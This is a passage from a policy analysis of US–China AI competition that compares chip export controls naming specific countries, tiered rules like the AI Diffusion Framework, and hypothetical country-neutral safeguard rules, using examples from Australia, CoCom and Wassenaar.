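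Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, because AI is hard to count and each side could misjudge the other's strength or fear falling permanently behind. Or both countries might neglect safety and lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over software, but think one might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

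Taiwan's chip factories make the danger of war more concrete. Triolo argues that Beijing might move against the island if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

Triolo also lists costs that he says the controls have already imposed:

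- **Lost business.** He puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but shows no calculation. Some losses are certain. Nvidia alone took a $4.5 billion charge when Washington restricted the H20, a chip it had designed for China. But its annual revenue had grown from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, so the controls were hardly crippling.
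- **Retaliation.** China has restricted exports of minerals that Western manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after new chip controls. The wider restrictions on rare earths in April 2025 followed Trump's tariffs, so AI policy can't take all the blame for them.
- **Lost benefits.** AI could improve health care and green technology in China, and Triolo says the designers of the controls almost never count this.
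- **Faster Chinese progress.** He reports that even Eric Schmidt now basically concedes that the controls have spurred China on.

The last of these matters most, because if it is true, the policy defeats itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) supports part of it. The controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain but also encouraged models and software that need less compute. The evidence on chips themselves points the other way. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, and China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022, including through a national investment fund set up in 2014.

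Triolo also plays down the military reasons for the controls, describing the companies behind China's best models as civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". But whatever the companies intended, the Chinese army is buying systems built on some of those models.

Supporters of the controls argue that if the United States eased the pressure, China would catch up. Its companies want many more advanced chips, and ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-month delay suggests that the latest restrictions matter. A closer race might also be more dangerous. Hatz cites a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals pose particular risks. If that is right, chip controls could make a race safer by keeping the two countries further apart, provided they didn't also make China much more determined.

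So far there is little sign that chip controls have pushed China into a race to AGI. After four years of controls, China's official plans still barely mention AGI. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, in which case the controls have helped to hold back a race. The idea of a race has had a more visible effect in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

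The United States also has options besides keeping the controls or giving them up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that it should reassure rivals about powerful AI in its own interest, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging. Washington could, for instance, decide against a crash programme for AGI and still refuse to sell China its best chips. In terms of the game, the first decision would make each side think the other more likely to hold back, and the second would limit the damage if that estimate was wrong. Such restraint is hard to prove, because rivals can't see what a company is training in its data centres as easily as they can count missiles.

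### What a single focus achieves

A named adversary draws attention that a general danger rarely gets. In January 2023, when the two parties agreed on very little, the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a special committee on competition with China. In 2022, Congress had approved $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, and many supporters cited China.

In September 2021, when Covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for future outbreaks, whatever their source. Congress never provided most of the money. The comparison with pandemics is imperfect, because chip factories bring jobs to particular districts and pandemic preparation mostly doesn't, but a plan to guard against every government that might misuse AI could easily lack most of its funding too.

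Concentrating on one adversary also builds expertise. Prosecutors and journalists have investigated chip smuggling to China closely enough for Epoch AI to estimate its size, and no comparable public estimate exists for Russia. Analysts who specialise in China can read its procurement notices and military patents in Chinese, and knowing thirty countries equally well would take far more people.

A shared adversary also makes it easier to get allies to cooperate. Japan and the Netherlands make machines that are essential to chip factories, and both restricted exports of them in 2023. Without those restrictions, China could have replaced some of the American equipment it had lost. Triolo says that Washington "dragged" both countries into the dispute and that they still resist parts of the policy. He and Heeks also say that Japan and South Korea are reluctant to support all the sanctions Washington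 wants. But allies that hesitate to act against China would probably be even more reluctant to support rules that might one day apply to them.

The same concentration can leave a government poorly prepared for the next threat. By McMaster's account, the fight against terrorism left American agencies less prepared to counter Chinese spies. The agencies had good reason to concentrate on terrorism after 2001, but they still had to rebuild the skills they had neglected. They would face the same problem if the next serious misuse of AI came from a country that few of their analysts had been studying.

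## Rules that name countries and rules that apply to every country

A rule that covered every country would still work if officials misjudged which government to fear next. But American officials have built most of their AI security rules around lists of countries, and they have lengthened several of those lists after the first versions proved too narrow.

### Who is on the American lists

The United States has no single list of dangerous countries. Each rule has its own.

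| Rule | Countries it names |
|---|---|
| Foreign-adversary list, January 2021 | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government of Venezuela |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China, with Macau added three months later |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | China and more than 40 other countries |
| Outbound-investment rules, January 2025 | China |
| Outbound-investment rules under the defence act for fiscal 2026 | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government |
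| Chip rule, November 2026 | Much the same countries as in 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

The foreign-adversary list lets the Commerce Department block technology from those countries in American communications and computer systems. It stems from a May 2019 presidential order that was "widely seen as largely aimed at China", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Commerce names China a ‘foreign adversary’ in final ICT supply chain rule*. The last entry in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, names "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro" and his regime rather than Venezuela. American forces captured Maduro in 2026 and his successors cooperate with Washington, so the list arguably doesn't cover the present Venezuelan government. A separate list in the eCFR, which limits transfers of Americans' personal data, does cover that government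 because it names Venezuela itself.

The chip controls show how a rule written for China can extend to other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains that the October 2023 version kept the licence requirement for all of China and added more products and countries. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were among those added. The rule also covered companies anywhere with headquarters in a country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, still described the purpose as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Officials would normally approve sales to most of the added countries, which were included mainly because chips might pass through them.

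The outbound-investment rules stop Americans from financing dangerous technology abroad. From January 2025 they banned investment in Chinese companies that train the largest AI models or build AI for military use or mass surveillance. In December 2025 Congress wrote such rules into the annual defence act and extended them to the other five governments on the adversary list. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the new regulations. The extension will probably change little, because sanctions already prevent most American investment in Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. It also covers no friendly governments, so it doesn't address critics' worries about them.

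AI companies keep lists too, but theirs name the countries they serve, so a country is excluded until a company adds it. OpenAI began blocking software developers in unlisted countries, including China, in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test. It now refuses any customer controlled from a country it doesn't serve, including any company more than half owned by businesses based there. The test didn't stop the fraudulent accounts Anthropic later found, and it doesn't restrict a security service in a country Anthropic serves.

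### The data-centre loophole

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips after Washington restricted chip sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't say whether that included renting a Chinese company time on chips that stayed in Malaysia. Chinese companies and the firms that rented chips to them assumed it didn't.

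The government closed this gap on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule after press reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling and overseas rentals. Officials now argue that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Lawyers writing in National Law Review openly mock that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the government letting the business grow for three years.

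The rule measures computing capacity in units of total processing performance (TPP). A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, and the embargoed group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out how the rule deals with obvious ways around it:

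- Data centres that share work count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its use across several.
- The rule covers a middleman in another country who trains models for a Chinese client.
- It still applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive.
- If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping.

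The rule exempts systems that only rank products or social media posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on to China. Chips for American companies operating in those countries need no licence if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption relies on the assumption that American companies won't pass chips on to China. The largest smuggling indictment concerns employees of an American company, the server maker Supermicro, although it was a seller rather than a buyer.

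Triolo had already questioned the reasoning behind such measures in The Cairo Review, arguing that no military-linked Chinese company would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, because no government would allow it. He is probably right about secret military data. But a civilian Chinese company can train a general model in Malaysia and bring the weights home, and the Chinese army is already buying systems built on such companies' models.

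The rule still has a weak point because it defines a company's nationality by its headquarters and ultimate owner, and companies can move. The Chinese founders of the AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, though nobody has shown that they did so to get around the chip rules.

### Licensed sales to China

A government that names a country in a rule can also make exceptions for it. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. For chips no more powerful than roughly the H200 or AMD's MI325X, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications.

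Sellers had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and that sales of a product to China would not exceed half its American sales. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. A 25% import duty accompanied the change, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Because the chips come from Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for testing, the US government could collect a share of each sale.

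Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but officials would still refuse by default if it wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the approvals covered about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

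The committee also complained that some approvals went to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026), Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received 31% of the approved chips, but only Tencent, with 17%, was on the Pentagon's list when the bureau approved its licences. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn the listing, and restored it in June. The criticism is therefore fair about Tencent and exaggerated about the others, though two departments did disagree about which Chinese companies were dangerous.

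Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than the bureau approved. Beijing has restricted imports to encourage its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and less than about $1 billion for the quarter before. Most of the waiting chips were probably not yet included in those sales, because Nvidia would then have received less than $6,000 for each of the 600,000, far below the usual price. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

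US policy was still changing in late November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that Washington did not yet need tighter limits on older Nvidia chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would attach further export controls to the next defence bill, with a vote likely in December. Within a year, Washington had legalised chip sales it used to refuse and begun restricting rentals, which it had previously tolerated, without any clear change in its view of China.

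### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies | No limit on chips |
| Middle | All other countries | A limited allocation for each country |
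| Bottom | 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Officials would presume refusal |

Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP by default, and up to twice that if its government made satisfactory security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The default allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies could get more by becoming "validated end users", which required meeting American standards for security and customer checks. A company based in a middle-tier country could then buy more than six times its country's allocation, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

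The framework also restricted the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. By default, officials would refuse exports of these weights outside the United States and the 18 allies (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The restriction did not cover models whose developers had published the weights.

This framework was the closest the US government has come to a country-neutral rule for AI. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) reports that officials would consider the quantity of compute and the buyer's security as well as the destination. Officials also cited human rights violations as a reason for control, and that reason could apply to many governments. But a country's tier mattered more than its conduct. For example, a Polish company faced limits that an Italian company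 did not, even if the Polish company was more careful.

The tiers offended friendly governments. India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely among all of them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It never enforced the rule, and formally repealed it only in November 2026. According to A&O Shearman, narrower controls "aimed at China" and Macau replaced the worldwide system.

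Nobody enforced the framework, so its effect on smuggling or misuse is unknown. The complaints were at least as much about its ranking of countries as about its worldwide reach, so they don't show that governments would reject a rule that treated all of them alike.

### Australia's country-agnostic laws

Australia has more experience with rules that don't name countries. Its 2018 foreign interference laws, which officials call "country-agnostic", apply the same tests whichever foreign government is involved. They made covert interference a crime and created a public register for people who try to influence Australian politics on behalf of a foreign government or a body close to one.

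The register mostly affected people who had nothing to hide. Former prime minister Kevin Rudd registered interviews with the BBC. Officials asked another former prime minister, Tony Abbott, to consider registering after he agreed to speak at a conservative conference with an American co-organiser, but he refused. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government wrote the laws, complained to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that the register showed no activity by the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party's organisation for building influence abroad, and he found it impossible to believe there was none. In 2024 a parliamentary committee called for substantial reform.

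Critics said that applying the rules to every country spread officials' attention over harmless links with friendly countries. That may be part of the problem, but a register that relies on people to declare themselves would miss covert agents even if it applied only to China. Australia also had reason to look beyond China. In 2024, Australian media reported that the government had expelled Indian intelligence officers for spying in 2020.

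Neutral wording did little to avoid offending China. In 2018 the Australian government barred suppliers from the country's 5G networks if a foreign government was likely to be able to give them orders outside Australian law. The rule named no country, but it was widely understood to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2020, while China was restricting imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods, its embassy gave journalists a list of 14 grievances that included both the 5G decision and the interference laws.

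Britain has since combined the two approaches. Its register, which opened in July 2025, applies basic duties to agents of any foreign government and stricter ones to agents of listed governments. The British government initially put Russia and Iran on the strict list but left out China, although members of parliament had pressed to add it. A mixed system lets a government direct more effort at the greatest threats, but the government may avoid naming a country whose trade it wants.

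### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Western governments once replaced export controls that targeted named countries with controls that named none. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Any member could veto another member's request for an exception to make a sensitive sale.

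CoCom could adjust its rules as the threat changed. It treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union until 1957, and more leniently in the 1980s, when the United States saw China as a partner against the Soviets. But its restrictions didn't stop every sensitive sale. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

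CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar is not directed against any state or group of states. It began with 33 members, including Russia and other former Soviet bloc countries, and India became the 42nd in 2017. China has never joined. The members agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and tell each other about some of the sales they refuse.

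They gave up the veto over one another's exports in exchange for the wider membership. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides on its own exports, and one member can approve a sale that another has refused. Changes to the control lists need every member's agreement, so Russia can block restrictions the others want, and it has held up many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies began adopting matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

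Neutrality caused only part of this weakness. Governments accepted CoCom's veto because they feared the Soviet Union and depended on American protection, and by 1994 both reasons had faded. A neutral agreement could also have stricter voting rules. But an agreement open to every government will probably admit some that the others want to restrain, and those governments can then use their membership to slow it down.

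### One chip order under three kinds of rule

Suppose a cloud company based in Malaysia orders 40,000 H200s for a new data centre. A Chinese AI developer wants to rent 10,000 of them. The security service of a friendly government wants 2,000 to track its critics abroad. Other customers will store valuable model weights there, and the company's security is poor.

Under rules that name countries, the order needed no licence in October 2022 because Malaysia isn't China. The 2023 version changed nothing for a genuinely Malaysian company, and the company's lawyers could argue that the Chinese rental was legal. Since November 2026 the order has needed a licence because Malaysia is on the list, and the Chinese rental is far above the limit of about 750 chips. Officials will consider American security and foreign policy, Malaysia's own export controls and its cooperation with Washington, according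 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The customer checks screen for owners in arms-embargoed countries, so the friendly security service would pass them. The remote-access rule doesn't require the company to protect its other customers' weights.

Under a tiered rule such as the Diffusion Framework, the order would come to about 640 million TPP, or 81% of Malaysia's basic allocation. If another Malaysian company had already imported 200 million TPP, the order would exceed what was left. The buyer could apply to become a validated end user, but it would have to improve its security and reconsider its Chinese business. These changes would help protect the model weights. The security service would probably still get its 2,000 chips, because the framework was much stricter about who could divert chips than about what friendly governments did with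 them.

**A country-neutral rule based on safeguards.** This rule is hypothetical, because no government has one like it for chips. Anyone who buys more than 10,000 advanced chips, in any country including the United States, must prove where the chips are, identify large customers, meet a fixed security standard and admit inspectors. The buyer must also refuse to allow certain uses, such as tracking dissidents. The Malaysian company fails at first because its security is poor. If it fixes that and turns away the security service, it can have all 40,000 chips. The Chinese developer can rent its 10,000 if it accepts the same conditions.

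Under a neutral rule, supporters of the focus on China would have to accept that a Chinese company that passed every test was entitled to the chips. Officials could add a test like Australia's, which would exclude companies whose government can secretly command them. Chinese companies would fail it because of China's intelligence law. But American companies might fail it too, because a US defence secretary threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model without restrictions.

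| | Named-country rule | Tiered rule | Safeguards rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest evasion | Buy or rent through an unlisted country | Divide an order among small buyers | Deceive or obstruct inspectors |
| Cost | Low for most buyers | Licences or allocations for most of the world | Inspections of every large data centre |
| Diplomatic offence | Strong, but limited to a few governments | Wide, including friends | Less discrimination, more intrusion |
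| Coverage | Listed countries and companies | Strict at the bottom, weak at the top | All large buyers, including American ones |

Changing the rules changes how people evade them but doesn't end evasion. The Diffusion Framework let each buyer outside the bottom tier have up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a simple exception, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is nearly 1,700 H200s, so 24 front companies could have bought the Malaysian company's 40,000. Under a safeguards rule, a government could let inspectors in, pass the inspection, and take over the data centre a year later.

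The burden of licensing is easy to underestimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that submitting a licence application takes about half an hour, but Nvidia says the vetting of its H200 sales took more than six months. Delays like that would be a far greater burden if they affected every large order in the world instead of only China's, unless inspectors could approve a company once and then check it periodically.

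How much diplomatic offence a rule causes depends partly on which countries it treats worst. The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026) that China threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out. Washington had long accepted bad relations with Beijing over chips, but its quarrel with allies over the Diffusion Framework was harder to justify because it needed their help to enforce the framework.

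Another option is a club in which membership depends more on a country's commitments than on its alliances. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe in which member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Critics object that clubs of advanced states can deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, as they say the nuclear regime has. Hatz also reports an argument that the Soviet Union rejected America's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead. China could see Chips for Peace the same way, even if its rules named no country.

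### Two strategies that mix the approaches

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed treating rival powers differently from terrorists and rogue states. They argued that rivals such as China and Russia are too strong for the United States simply to deny them AI, so it should deter them from trying to dominate the world with it. They wanted the great powers to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, which are harder to deter but easier to shut out. The plan also calls for the United States to stay competitive, partly by making more chips at home.

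Their version of deterrence is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each government knows this and therefore holds back. To keep AI from rogue actors, governments would track every advanced chip, guard model weights and require developers to build in safeguards. The US and China could cooperate on this even as rivals.

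The plan partly addresses the criticism of the focus on China, because it treats proliferation to weaker actors as a separate danger with its own measures. Its proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage is less convincing. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. To sabotage an AI project, it would have to act before any attack, on uncertain evidence about what is happening inside a data centre. It may start a war over an ordinary product if it strikes too early, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have copied the model elsewhere.

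The threat would also not deter lesser misuse, since nobody would bomb a data centre in response to Russian spies using Claude to steal drone software. The plan also barely addresses the case of a friendly government that uses legally bought chips to track dissidents. Chip tracking would show where those chips were, but not how they were being used.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, doubts that access to AI capabilities can be denied for long. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that once one developer has a new capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so keeping it scarce would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She suggests using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, which she calls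 an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

If a frontier model can find serious software flaws, its developer could give it to hospitals, power companies and the people who maintain common software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had an equally capable model. If a model begins to help people make pathogens, governments could tighten screening of DNA orders and detect outbreaks better. These defences work against a Chinese spy, an Iranian hacker or an American extremist, so nobody has to predict which of them will attack.

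The main objection is that some defences take too long to prepare. Open-weight models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine needs factories as well as a design. Some pathogens may have no adequate defence. Governments would also have to pay for precautions against attacks that haven't happened, and Congress declined to do this on the scale proposed after Covid.

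The buffer also gives no protection against the leading companies and the governments that can command them, because they already have the capability while everyone else is preparing. For the next few years, those governments are those of the United States and perhaps China, so a country worried about either would need another defence.

Export controls can still help under Toner's proposal by giving countries more time to protect themselves. If the strongest open-weight models continued to come from China, and the six-month delay that ChinaTalk expects from the latest restrictions applied fully to those models, a four-month buffer would become ten months. Controls aimed at China would then give every other country more time to protect itself, including from governments that are not on any American list.
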